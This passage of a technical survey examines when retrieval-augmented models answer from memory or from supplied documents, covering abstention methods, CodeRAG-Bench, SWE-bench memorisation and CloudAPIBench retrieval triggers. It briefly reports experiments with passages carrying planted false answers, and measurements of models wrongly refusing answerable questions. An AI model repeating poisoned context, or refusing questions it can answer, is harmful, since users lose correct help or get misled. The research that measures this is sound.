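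1. Measure the model's confidence in its answer. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and kept the higher one. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct.
2. Label the context as sufficient or insufficient. Here they used FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper autorater, which reads the passages in chunks and accepts the context if any single chunk is sufficient.
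3. Fit a *logistic regression*, a simple statistical model that turns the two signals into an estimated chance that the answer is wrong.
4. Choose a threshold, and decline to answer whenever the estimated chance of an error is above it.

If c is the confidence and s is 1 for a sufficient context and 0 otherwise, the regression has the form

chance of error = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w₀ + w₁c + w₂s

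The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ come from questions with known answers. Suppose that they are 2, −4 and −1.5, and that the system declines when the chance of error is above 20%:

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context | 4% chance of error: answer | 18%: answer |
| Insufficient context | 17%: answer | 50%: decline |

With these invented weights, an answer passes if the model is confident, even when the context does not support it, or if the context is sufficient, even when the model is unsure. A document-only verifier would reject both answers in the bottom row. Raising the threshold increases coverage and usually lowers accuracy, so a medical service might choose a low threshold and a brainstorming tool a high one.

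Joren and colleagues compared this method with using confidence alone when both answered the same share of questions. Adding the sufficiency label increased the proportion of answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The largest gain, more than 10%, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions with the lowest estimated risk. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions.

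For Gemma on Musique, the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly and was usually wrong even with sufficient context, so knowing that the context was sufficient was little help in deciding whether to trust the answer. A sufficiency check is most useful for a generator that can use sufficient documents well.

Training the model to decline was less successful. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 Musique examples, after changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 questions with insufficient context. The share of test questions the model declined fell from 12% to 2%, and its share of correct answers fell from 29% to 23%.

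Another approach compares the model's confidence with and without the passages. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the opposite mistake, refusing a question that the model can answer. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it usually got right, but it refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages.

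The method first measures how uncertain the model is without passages and how much the passages change that uncertainty. If the model seems able to answer from memory, it may do so. Otherwise, the system decides whether to refuse. Compared with a single confidence threshold, this cut wrongful refusals from 77% to 28% for a model with no special training, and raised the share of responses that were either correct answers or justified refusals from 44% to 52%. This test used only irrelevant passages, where ignoring the context is always the right choice.

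Both methods use confidence to decide whether to answer. Confidence can also help decide whether to fetch documentation, as in experiments with CloudAPIBench, a benchmark of calls to cloud services.

### The parametric answer rate

A simpler statistic gives a rough idea of how often a system answers correctly without support. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, define the *parametric answer rate* as

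correct answers on questions where no retrieved document contains the answer / all questions where no retrieved document contains the answer

They retrieved five passages for each question and searched them for the text of the reference answer. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 14.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 1.9% on PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects. *Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies almost the same measure to questions about images and gives it a more careful name, "unsupported correctness rate".

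Park and Lee interpret a higher parametric answer rate as a sign of greater parametric knowledge. The rate is easy to compute, but this interpretation is doubtful. GPT-4o-mini answered 59% of all TriviaQA questions correctly with no passages, about four times its parametric answer rate. Part of the gap is probably because the questions on which retrieval fails tend to be about obscure subjects, where the model also has less parametric knowledge. The unhelpful passages may also have made the model less likely to answer from memory.

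The rate can be too high as well as too low. It counts lucky guesses, as Zhang and colleagues' measure of leakage does, and searching for the exact text of an answer misses passages that express it in other words. A comparable rate for Qwen3-32B on the device logs would be 43%, although there was nothing to remember. Subtracting the success rate on matched questions about invented facts would give a better estimate of recall.

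### Telling a model to use only the context

How often a model answers from memory also depends on the prompt. When Park and Lee told the models to write "unanswerable" if they could not find the answer, the share of the same TriviaQA questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly fell from 14.3% to 8.1%, even though its knowledge had not changed.

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, found a far stronger effect in September 2026. The main subject of the study is tampering with retrieved text, but its control experiments bear directly on the use of memory. Fasolino asked a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about well-known people and places, with 147 runs in each condition:

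| | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| No passages, told to answer from its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Retrieved passages, told to answer only from them | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant passages, told to answer only from them | 0% | 100% |

With irrelevant passages, the model never gave answers that it could clearly give without them. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team without passages, but replied "Not enough information" when the retriever failed to find the team. Even passages retrieved for the question lowered the score by six points, mainly when the search had missed the answer.

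Without passages, the model had no context to answer from and needed different instructions, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. The 147 runs used only 37 distinct questions. If each question counts once, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. But a fall from 84% to zero is too large for either problem to explain.

The instruction told the model to use only the context and gave it a phrase for declining. Joren and colleagues also told their models to use only the search results, but their prompt did not mention declining, and the models still gave many correct answers that the results did not support. The option to decline may therefore matter more than the word "only", although the two studies also used different models and questions.

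*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison. All the prompts told three small models to use only the context, and some also told them to abstain if the context was not enough. When the evidence was missing, this extra rule reduced the share of questions Phi-4-mini answered from 26.7% to 1.0% on one question set. The other two models answered less than 4% even without the rule. However, the models had to mark every response "answer" or "abstain", so even the prompts without the rule gave them a way to decline.

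Other models follow such instructions less closely. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), the same instruction led GPT-4o to decline all 100 questions that came without evidence, but GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) reports that base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, often answered correctly from memory when the prompt told them to decline. Qwen3-32B ignored the instruction for nearly all of the insufficient device logs, perhaps because those logs, unlike Fasolino's irrelevant passages, seemed to contain the answer.

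An instruction can therefore determine whether a model uses its memory, but how well it works depends on the model and on how relevant the passages appear. Any figure for correct but unsupported answers should come with the exact prompt. A prompt can also be too strict, as Thakur and colleagues found when a context-only prompt from another benchmark made models decline many questions they could have answered.

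### What carries over to code

The distinction between support and correctness also applies to code, where correctness is easier to measure. Joren and colleagues needed a language model to judge whether answers were correct. By that method, GPT-4o scored 61% on Musique with insufficient context, but it scored only 44% when they searched its answers for the reference text. The text search rejected "Jerry Buss" because the reference was "Gerald Hatten Buss". Unit tests avoid this problem because they check what a program does, not how it is written, though they can miss errors on inputs that nobody thought to test.

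Running the code could also strengthen selective generation. A system with the right version of the library installed can detect that `df.applymap` crashes, which is better evidence than the model's confidence. But requests often come without tests for the user's task, and a program that runs without crashing may still give the wrong result. In those cases, the sufficiency label and the confidence score would still be useful.

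In code, a model is unlikely to guess an unfamiliar function name, but it can easily guess an argument that has only two possible values. When scoring uses k = 10, one correct sample in ten is enough, so a model choosing between the two values at random succeeds 99.9% of the time and appears to know the answer.

The looser definition of sufficiency works poorly for code, because the old `applymap` page would meet it. In Setiawan's experiments, when one passage contained a planted false answer, the three models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, despite the explicit rule to abstain. Across all the methods tested, 60% of the answers repeated the planted falsehood and 4% gave the true answer. A sufficiency check for code would therefore also have to compare each page with the installed version of the library.

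Nobody can apply "answer only from the context" literally to code, as with RaCGEval's labels. A workable rule would be to call only library functions that the supplied pages document. A program can check part of this by comparing the names of the called functions with the pages. Like any check for support, this would not show whether the model relied on the pages.

Autoraters may also be less accurate on technical documents than on encyclopedia passages. *SkillPager* (2026), a system that selects parts of written procedures for AI agents, uses a language model to judge whether the selected text contains the steps, parameters and constraints that a task needs. The model's verdicts matched human labels in 82% of 96 cases, compared with 93% for the autorater on ordinary questions. The sample was harder than usual because the model's three repeated verdicts had disagreed in half of the cases,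 but even in the unanimous half, the verdicts matched human labels only 85% of the time.

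## CodeRAG-Bench: how much the right documents add

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared the scores of ten models with and without the gold documents. This comparison measures how much the documents help a model, which a label marking them as sufficient does not. For GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, the effect ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 28 percentage points.

### Six sets of tasks

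The benchmark combines existing sets of Python tasks, and the type of gold document depends on the set:

| Test set | Task | Gold document | GPT-4o without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Complete a short function from its description | The same problem with its solution | 75.6% → 92.6% |
| MBPP | Write a short function from a brief request | The same problem with its solution | 79.4% → 81.4% |
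| DS-1000 | Solve a data science problem with one of seven common libraries, such as pandas | Documentation for the functions in the reference solution | 52.7% → 51.2% |
| ODEX | Answer a practical coding question, with 79 libraries across the set | Documentation for the functions in the reference solution | 44.6% → 44.2% |
| RepoEval | Fill in a missing function in a software project | A 20-line snippet of the missing function | 32.4% → 46.1% |
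| SWE-bench Lite | Resolve a reported issue in a software project | The files that the real fix changed | 2.3% → 30.7% |

Another set, LiveCodeBench, has no published solutions from which to derive gold documents, so the models attempted it only without them.

The scores are pass@1, with one program per task, except on SWE-bench Lite, where Wang and colleagues sampled 21 answers and chose one by majority vote. They found that GPT-4o stayed at around 1–2% without this procedure. Its rise from 7 to 92 solved tasks out of 300 therefore depended on repeated sampling as well as on the files.

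### Some gold documents contain the answer

One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the decimal part of a number. Its gold document is the same description followed by the solution, `return number % 1.0`, so the model only has to copy a line. With gold documents like this, the HumanEval score of StarCoder2-7B, a small model trained on code, rose from 31.7% to 94.5%.

Not every model benefited so much. Llama 3 8B rose only from 57.9% to 65.2%, so it failed more than a third of the tasks even with the solution in its prompt. On MBPP, GPT-4o gained two points and still failed almost a fifth of the tasks, although the same documents raised DeepSeekCoder-33B from 61.0% to 92.2%. A small gain is therefore poor evidence that the documents lacked needed information.

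The RepoEval snippets also contain at least part of the answer. In SWE-bench Lite, the gold files show the model where to make the change and what the existing code looks like. Without them, the model has only the issue report and must edit code it cannot see. The 28-point gain comes from supplying the code to be edited rather than a manual.

Only DS-1000 and ODEX test library documentation in the ordinary sense, and GPT-4o gained nothing on either. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* found a large gain on pandas tasks, but those tasks came from examples in the documentation pages, so the right page often nearly gave the answer. A DS-1000 page describes a function used in the reference solution, and the model still has to work out how to apply it to the task.

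### The memorisation hypothesis

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o gained nothing because it already knew the libraries. Both sets mostly use common libraries, which a strong model may have memorised well enough not to need the documentation. Most of the smaller code models did improve on ODEX, by up to 5.2 points, which fits this explanation.

If they are right, documentation should help more with less familiar libraries. To test this, they selected the ODEX tasks that use the benchmark's 20 least common libraries and called the subset ODEX-hard. GPT-4o scored 20.7% on this subset without documentation and 27.6% with the gold pages.

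The paper does not give the size of the subset, and the released CodeRAG-Bench data has no separate file for it. However, every score is a multiple of 1/29, which implies that the subset has 29 tasks. GPT-4o therefore went from six solved tasks to eight. The paper reports that documentation from most retrievers improved results by 20.3–40.1%. These gains are relative, and for GPT-3.5 the top figure corresponds to a rise from five solved tasks to seven.

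Two tasks are weak evidence for one model, but eight of the ten models solved more ODEX-hard tasks with the gold pages, and the other two solved the same number. The average gain was about five points, compared with one point on ODEX as a whole. The ten results are not independent, though, because all the models attempted the same 29 tasks, so a few unusually helpful pages could have produced most of the gains.

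The libraries are also less obscure than "least common" suggests. The paper's examples include `sqlite3` and `ftplib`, which come with Python, and Flask, a popular tool for building websites. They are rare in ODEX but not in the code that models learn from. ODEX-hard therefore compares familiar libraries with somewhat less familiar ones, so a small difference is to be expected even if the hypothesis is correct.

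### What a zero gap can hide

An unchanged score does not show that the model ignored the documents. The model may have read a page and found nothing new, or copied a call it could have recalled from memory.

Gains and losses can also cancel out. If G is the share of tasks that a model solves only with the document, and L is the share that it solves only without it, then

score with document − score without document = G − L

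On the 1,000 tasks of DS-1000, GPT-4o's score fell by 1.5 points, or 15 tasks. It may have lost 15 tasks and gained none, or lost 100 and gained 85. In the second case, the documents would have changed 185 results with little effect on the score. Wang and colleagues report only the totals, so the numbers of tasks gained (G) and lost (L) are unknown. Even these numbers would not isolate the documents' effect, because some of the changes would be due to chance.

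Retrieved documents can also make a model's code worse. Wang and colleagues read through failed answers to ODEX tasks with retrieved documents and found that models often copied functions from the prompt, sometimes overwriting the function they were supposed to write. One task was to find the values that two pandas series have in common. The retriever supplied a page about `join_segmentations`, a function from an image-processing library, and the model relied on that page and called the function, so its code was wrong.

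The gold pages depend on one reference solution, which also limits what the gap can show. In one ODEX task, the code must send HTTP headers to a client, and the gold page describes `socket.send`, the function in the reference solution. According to the page, this function may send only part of the data. A careful programmer might prefer Python's `socket.sendall`, which continues until it has sent everything, but its page is not a gold document.

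A check that compared a program's calls with the gold pages would treat `sendall` as unsupported, even if the program worked. The `send` page would also be little help to a model that was going to use `sendall`, so the measured gain could be smaller than documentation in general would provide. DS-1000 tasks average only 1.4 gold pages and ODEX tasks 1.2, so many reasonable alternatives have no gold page.

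### A language that models barely know

Form, a programming language that particle physicists use to process very long algebraic expressions, is at the other extreme from pandas. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) tested open-weight models with up to 756 billion parameters on writing Form. One benchmark, Instruct-100, consists of 100 open-ended requests. Without documentation, none of the models tested produced a program that ran. With the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide in the prompt, the six larger models produced running programs for between 8% and 65% of the requests.

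Chargeishvili also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on Form programs and questions about the language. The study tested several versions of it with and without the guide:

| Form training given to Qwen3-8B | Programs that ran, without guide → with guide |
|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% |
| 2,465 examples, all fully specified computations | 29% → 62% |
| 4,633 examples of several kinds | 83% → 88% |

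This tests the memorisation hypothesis more directly than ODEX-hard does, because the requests, the guide and the underlying model stay the same and only the training differs. The guide added 34 points when the model knew no Form and five when it had learned the language well. Another version was trained on the same 4,633 examples but never with the guide in the prompt, and its score fell from 88% to 85% when the guide was added.

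The model with the fullest training also scored 97.7% without documentation on 664 fully specified computations, where the output had to match exactly, while the best of the larger models scored 75.5% with the guide. All of its correct programs were ungrounded, so a verifier that required documents would have blocked every one. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Chargeishvili created both the training data and the tests, which may share conventions that the other models had no chance to learn.

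A program that runs may still be wrong. One Instruct-100 request was to build a sum of powers in a loop. The fine-tuned model's program ran without error but overwrote the sum at each step, so it printed only the last term, x⁵. Chargeishvili could check the output against a reference for 89 of the requests. The fine-tuned model matched the reference in 18.0% of them, and the best larger models in 5.6%. These figures understate correctness because many requests were vague enough to allow several reasonable programs, but the gap between running and being correct is large.

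Nor is it quite true that the larger models knew no Form. On another benchmark, a set of 32 harder but self-contained problems, 22 have outputs that can be checked:

| Checked solutions out of 22 | Without guide | With guide |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 9 | 12 |

Chargeishvili attributes the contrast to the tasks, because these problems resemble general symbolic programming and Instruct-100 depends more on idioms specific to Form. That may be part of the explanation, but a program has to be valid Form to run, so a model that solves eight of these problems must have learned some of the syntax. A score of zero on 100 other requests probably reflects how those requests were worded or presented as well as the models' knowledge of Form.

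### A newer comparison with code and documentation separated

GPT-4o and the other models in the 2024 comparison are much less capable than current ones, so their scores are not reliable estimates of how much documentation adds today. The difference between the ndonnx and Numba results in Li and colleagues' 2026 tests suggests that the gain still depends heavily on the library.

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made a related comparison with four recent models: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered questions about ten well-known Python projects rather than writing code. Each model worked in three conditions: with no access to the project, with the project's code but no documentation, and with both. For the second condition, the researchers deleted the documentation files and all comments and descriptions inside the code.

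They wrote two kinds of question. The answers to 528 of them can be worked out from the code, and another 100 have reference answers written from the documentation alone. GPT-5.4 graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and how specific they were:

| Average score of the four models, from 0 to 1 | No project | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answerable from code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
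| Questions based on documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

Documentation barely changed scores on the first kind of question and raised them by 0.071 on the second. The test's design partly explains the first result, because the researchers had removed from those reference answers any claims that could not be confirmed from the code. The second result is more informative because it shows that even when a question came from the documentation, models could reconstruct most of the answer from the code, and the documentation mainly made their answers more complete.

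An answer can earn points for naming particular files and functions even when its claims are wrong, so the high scores without the project do not mean that models correctly answered half of the questions from memory. On the documentation questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without access to the project scored 3.5 out of 5 for specificity but only 2.4 for accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues take the higher score on documentation questions as a sign that models remember documentation better than implementation details. This is plausible, since tutorials and forum posts repeat what the documentation explains and rarely discuss a project's internal code. But the two sets of questions came from different procedures, so the documentation questions may just be easier.

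### Models that remember the projects

The ten projects in Code-QA-Bench come from SWE-bench, the larger collection that includes SWE-bench Lite. SWE-bench tasks are real issues from public projects, and their fixes are also public. In the without-documents condition, a model that remembers the fix can solve the task without seeing the project. GPT-4o solved only 2.3% of tasks in this condition, but newer models remember much more.

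OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for this in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had checked. GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to elicit details it had not given them. All three reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact code change for one task after seeing part of a sentence from the task's description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI selected these examples and does not say how many tasks each model could recall.

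One of OpenAI's cases is a task from Django, a framework for building websites. Its hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that `edit_only` had been added to Django around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it implemented the parameter. It passed a test by using remembered release notes that nobody had supplied. An evaluator who looked only at the test result might have concluded that the description was sufficient.

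Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimate how common such recall is. Human experts gave four models the task descriptions piece by piece, but no access to the code, and looked for correct details that the prompt had not mentioned. Every model recalled something specific for more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and actual lines of the fix or details of the tests for more than 18%.

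A model that can recall details may not need them to solve the task. To measure whether it does, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects and had models work on them as coding agents, which can search files, edit code and run commands. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug without changing its behaviour. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`.

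| Tasks solved | Original project | Disguised project |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, on 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The models lost 6 to 14 points, and renaming alone caused most of the loss for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. The agents also needed many more steps and spent over 80% of them exploring the project. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and arrived at the same fix.

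Misleading names could also explain part of the loss, because they make code harder to understand even for someone who has never seen it. "Ledger", for example, is a poor name for a database query. The newer tasks help test this explanation because the model could not have learned their fixes. If the disguise had hurt performance on them in the same proportion as on the older tasks, GPT-5.4-mini would have lost four or five of the 19 it solved, but it lost none overall. This supports recall as the main explanation, although the test was small and used only one model. The agents kept most of their performance despite the disguise, so they were not simply reciting fixes.

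Models can also fail to reproduce fixes they have seen. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 30 bugs that leading systems consistently failed to fix even though their models had seen the fixes. In 16 of them, the system did not find the right place in the code. The gold files in SWE-bench Lite supply that location, so they could help a model use a fix it already remembers. Some of the gain from adding those files may then come from memory, and subtracting the model's score without documents would not remove that part.

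Recall can extend to whole projects. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents received a specification and had to build a working codebase from scratch, and each specification was based on a public project. The study measured copying by splitting the generated code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens, the small units into which software divides code, and counting how many also occurred in the original:

containment = runs of 12 tokens found in both / all runs of 12 tokens in the generated code

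Although Claude Fable 5 had a specification to work from, its code overlapped with already public code by more than 50% on 30 of the 186 tasks and by more than 75% on 13, with a maximum of 98%. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 also showed strong signs of recall, but eight other models never exceeded 50%. Some overlap is inevitable, since a specification can dictate names and common code looks alike everywhere, but a 98% match across a codebase is very hard to explain that way.

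Newer tasks reduce the risk of recall, but they can have other faults. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro because OpenAI's tests found less recall on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken.

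## CloudAPIBench: when documentation helps and when it gets in the way

If models need less documentation for functions they have memorised, documentation should help less with functions that appeared often in training data. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* by counting appearances. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 Python tasks that each need one function from the cloud computing platforms Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure.

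Each task is an unfinished program that sets up the necessary variables, describes the next step in a comment such as "Add a user to an IAM group", and stops just before the function name. The model has to write the call, in this case to `add_user_to_group`.

To estimate how familiar models were with each function, the researchers counted how often its name occurred in AWS- and Azure-related files in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. They classed functions with more than 100 occurrences as common and those with at most 10 as rare. The published percentages imply 205 tasks with common functions, 267 with rare ones and 150 in between. The researchers acknowledge that the counts are noisy. For GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, the counts are only a proxy.

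### Checking a call without running it

The benchmark never contacts the cloud services. For each function, Jain and colleagues made a *stub*, an empty function with the same parameters. Python can *bind* a call to a stub by matching each argument to a parameter, which fails if a required argument is missing or the function has no such parameter. A call is valid if it binds to the stub of the right function. The function `add_user_to_group`, for example, requires a `GroupName` and a `UserName`:

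| Arguments in the call | Binds? | Does what the user wants? |
|---|---|---|
| `GroupName="admins", UserName="ana"` | Yes | Yes |
| `Group="admins", UserName="ana"` | No | No |
| `GroupName="ana", UserName="admins"` | Yes | No, the values are swapped |

A valid call may therefore still fail unit tests. Binding does not check the values of the arguments, and the benchmark does not check any code after the first call. A wrong function name can also make that later code worse. In another version of the paper, Jain and colleagues took 171 real AWS programs, cut each one off after a function name, and replaced the name with an invented one, such as `fetch_item` for `get_item`. The similarity score between StarCoder2-15B's continuations and the original code fell from 43.9% to 39.7%. This is a small effect, and code that differs from the original may still work.

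### Common functions and rare ones

Without documentation, GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 93.66% of the tasks with common functions, 78.67% of those in between and 38.58% of those with rare functions. The much smaller StarCoder2-3B scored 84.39%, 37.33% and 11.61%. All 12 models tested did worse as functions became rarer. GPT-4o solved nearly three times as many of HumanEval's general programming problems as StarCoder2-3B, but was only nine percentage points ahead on common functions. Recalling a common function seems much easier for a model than solving a new problem.

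GPT-4o failed on 164 of the tasks with rare functions. In 87 of them it called a function that does not exist, in 55 it called the right function with the wrong arguments, and in 22 it called a real but unsuitable function.

Some of its valid calls to rare functions were probably guesses. The comment "Send DTMF tones to the current call" contains almost the whole function name, `send_dtmf_tones`. "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment" is less helpful, because the function is called `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. For that task, CodeGemma-7B invented `get_latest_upgrade_details`.

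*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) reports an even larger contrast from a small test at Huawei. Four models invented an average of 12.75% of their calls to outside libraries, but 85.25% of their calls to functions from an internal project. The models had little chance of learning the internal names in training. Larger models did only slightly better.

### What a wrong page costs

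Jain and colleagues had the model write a trial call, used that call to search for a documentation page, and had the model rewrite the call with that page in the prompt. When the search always found the right page, StarCoder2-3B's valid calls rose from 41.80% to 86.82% across all tasks, even though the page contained only the function's name and a list of its arguments. The full documentation used 13 times as much text and raised the score only to 88.75%. A list of arguments is especially useful here because, when the model calls the right function, binding checks only the arguments.

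Real retrievers make mistakes, so the researchers also built one that supplied a single page, which was the right one half the time. With this retriever, StarCoder2-3B's rate of valid calls rose from 11.61% to 46.07% for rare functions but fell from 84.39% to 67.32% for common ones.

A simple model shows why memory can be the better policy for common functions. Let p be the share of tasks for which the retriever finds the right page, r the success rate with a right page, w the rate with a wrong page, and m the rate from memory. Then

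success with retrieval = p × r + (1 − p) × w

and retrieval beats memory only if

p > (m − w) / (r − w)

Jain and colleagues found that documentation helped with common functions only when the retriever returned the right page more than about 80% of the time. At 50%, the score was 67.32%. Together, these figures imply that the model succeeded roughly 96% of the time with the right page and roughly 39% with a wrong one, which is about 11 points above and 45 points below its score from memory. With rare functions, a wrong page could lower the score by at most 11.61 points, because StarCoder2-3B succeeded only 11.61% of the time from memory.

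Documentation hurt GPT-4o more than it hurt the smaller model. GPT-4o's rate of valid calls fell from 93.66% to 54.63% for common functions, although it rose from 38.58% to 47.94% for rare ones. A model that followed every page would score about 50%, so GPT-4o apparently followed the page nearly every time, even for functions it could usually call correctly without documentation. The supplied text began "Use the following API information as reference", and GPT-4o's training to follow instructions may have made it interpret this more literally than StarCoder2-3B did.

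The experiment probably overstates the loss in a working system. The researchers fixed the retriever's accuracy at 50% for all functions, but the search query came from the model's trial call. When that call had the right name, as it usually did for common functions, an ordinary keyword search would normally find the right page.

Chen and colleagues studied pandas and four less common libraries, using an ordinary keyword search to supply five documentation pages at a time. Of all the tasks on the less common libraries, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved 45% only with the pages and 4% only without them. In one failure with the pages, the search found the right page, for a function called `starts_with`, but also the page for `ends_with`, and the model chose `ends_with`. It succeeded when it had only the right page.

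### Two triggers for retrieval

Jain and colleagues tried to use documentation to help with rare functions without hurting performance on common ones. They still had the model write a trial call, but retrieved a page only if there was a sign of trouble.

*Index lookup* checks whether the function in the trial call exists and keeps the call if it does. With this trigger, StarCoder2-3B's rate of valid calls to common functions recovered to 85.37%, slightly above its score from memory. For rare functions the rate was 35.96%, ten points lower than when it always retrieved a page, because the lookup misses calls that use a real but unsuitable function or the right function with wrong arguments. Over all tasks, index lookup was barely better than always retrieving (54.98% against 54.50%). Newer systems such as *DeepGroundRepair* still use this kind of check.

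The other trigger is low confidence in the function name. A model writes a name as several tokens and assigns each a probability, and Jain and colleagues took the lowest as the measure of confidence. Suppose a model writes `delete_blobs` as `delete`, `_` and `blobs`, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.8, the minimum of 0.55 would trigger retrieval, but the average of 0.84 would not, despite the model's doubt about `blobs`. The measure leaves out the arguments because a model can be unsure which of several acceptable values to write.

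Jain and colleagues plotted the results for this trigger but did not list exact scores. Raising the threshold steadily improved calls to rare functions and left common ones almost unchanged, until retrieval became so frequent that wrong pages made results worse. The best threshold for StarCoder2-3B was between 0.7 and 0.8.

They then combined the two, retrieving a page if the function did not exist or the confidence was below 0.8, and tested the largest model from each of five families. Three of the results were:

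| | GPT-4o | DeepSeekCoder-33B | StarCoder2-15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common functions: no page | 93.7% | 90.2% | 88.8% |
| Common functions: always a page | 54.6% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Common functions: combined trigger | 94.2% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| Rare functions: no page | 38.6% | 34.8% | 24.7% |
| Rare functions: always a page | 47.9% | 51.3% | 49.4% |
| Rare functions: combined trigger | 55.4% | 55.4% | 46.4% |

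GPT-4o received a page for 3% of the tasks with common functions and 51% of those with rare ones. It did better on rare functions than when it always had a page, presumably because it kept the valid calls it could already write. Across all tasks, its score rose from 66.4% without pages to 74.6%, whereas always supplying one lowered it to 51.5%. The threshold came from tests on the same 622 tasks, though with a different model, so the gain might be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

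A system can also be uncertain whether the retrieved page is relevant. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) found that retrieval sometimes improved generated code and sometimes degraded it, and recommends leaving out retrieved material when its relevance is doubtful. Doing so could complement the combined trigger, which depends only on the model's trial call and accepts whatever page the search returns.

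### When a remembered function has changed

Both triggers can miss a function that the model remembers well but that has since changed. Three changes in pandas show how:

| Change | Index lookup | Confidence | Binding to a current stub |
|---|---|---|---|
| `applymap` no longer exists | Retrieves a page, if the index is up to date | Probably high, so no page | Detects the problem |
| `df.drop("price", 1)` fails because the second argument now needs its name, `axis=1` | No page | Probably high, so no page | Detects the problem |
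| `groupby` now leaves out categories with no rows unless told otherwise | No page | Probably high, so no page | Misses the problem |

In the `groupby` case, the code runs without an error and can return a different table. The model's confidence is unlikely to help catch this, because a model trained on thousands of examples of the old usage would probably give the name a high probability.

Evidence from factual questions supports this. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) asked six models who held various posts or owned various companies, and tested whether measures of uncertainty could detect answers that had changed since training. Each method was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random changed fact above a random unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Methods based on uncertainty or correctness scored 0.49 to 0.57, while a classifier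 trained on the models' internal activations to recognise changed facts scored 0.83 to 0.95. The activations therefore contained some sign that a fact might be out of date. Nobody has shown that the same holds for library functions.

A simple improvement would be to bind the trial call to a current stub before accepting it, instead of checking only the name. This would catch the change to `drop`, and it would have flagged 142 of GPT-4o's 164 failures on rare functions, compared with 87 for the name check alone. It would still miss changes in behaviour.

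Another option is to measure beforehand what a model knows. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, tested whether models could recognise, recall the details of, understand and apply the functions of pandapower, a library for simulating electricity grids. For each request, their system estimates which functions the program will need and supplies documentation where the model is weak. This was nearly as accurate as supplying every layer of documentation, and used 41% of the prompt text. Because the test questions come from the documentation, repeating the test after a new release should reveal functions the model remembers in an outdated form.

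### Correct code from faulty pages

A page for the right function can still contain mistakes. In their tests, Chen and colleagues altered one part of each page at a time. Besides deleting examples and adding the false prefix `func_`, they deleted other parts, replaced function names with synonyms, added a parameter that does not exist, and renamed the real parameters. The table gives the range of results for four models, relative to their pass rates with the original pages. For instance, a 37% fall could mean solving 38% of tasks instead of 60%.

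| Fault | Less common libraries | pandas |
|---|---|---|
| Example code deleted | −75% to −58% | −51% to −36% |
| Parameter list deleted | 0% to +3% | −4% to +3% |
| Description deleted | −10% to +3% | −4% to +7% |
| Prefix on names in examples | −37% to −5% | −20% to 0% |
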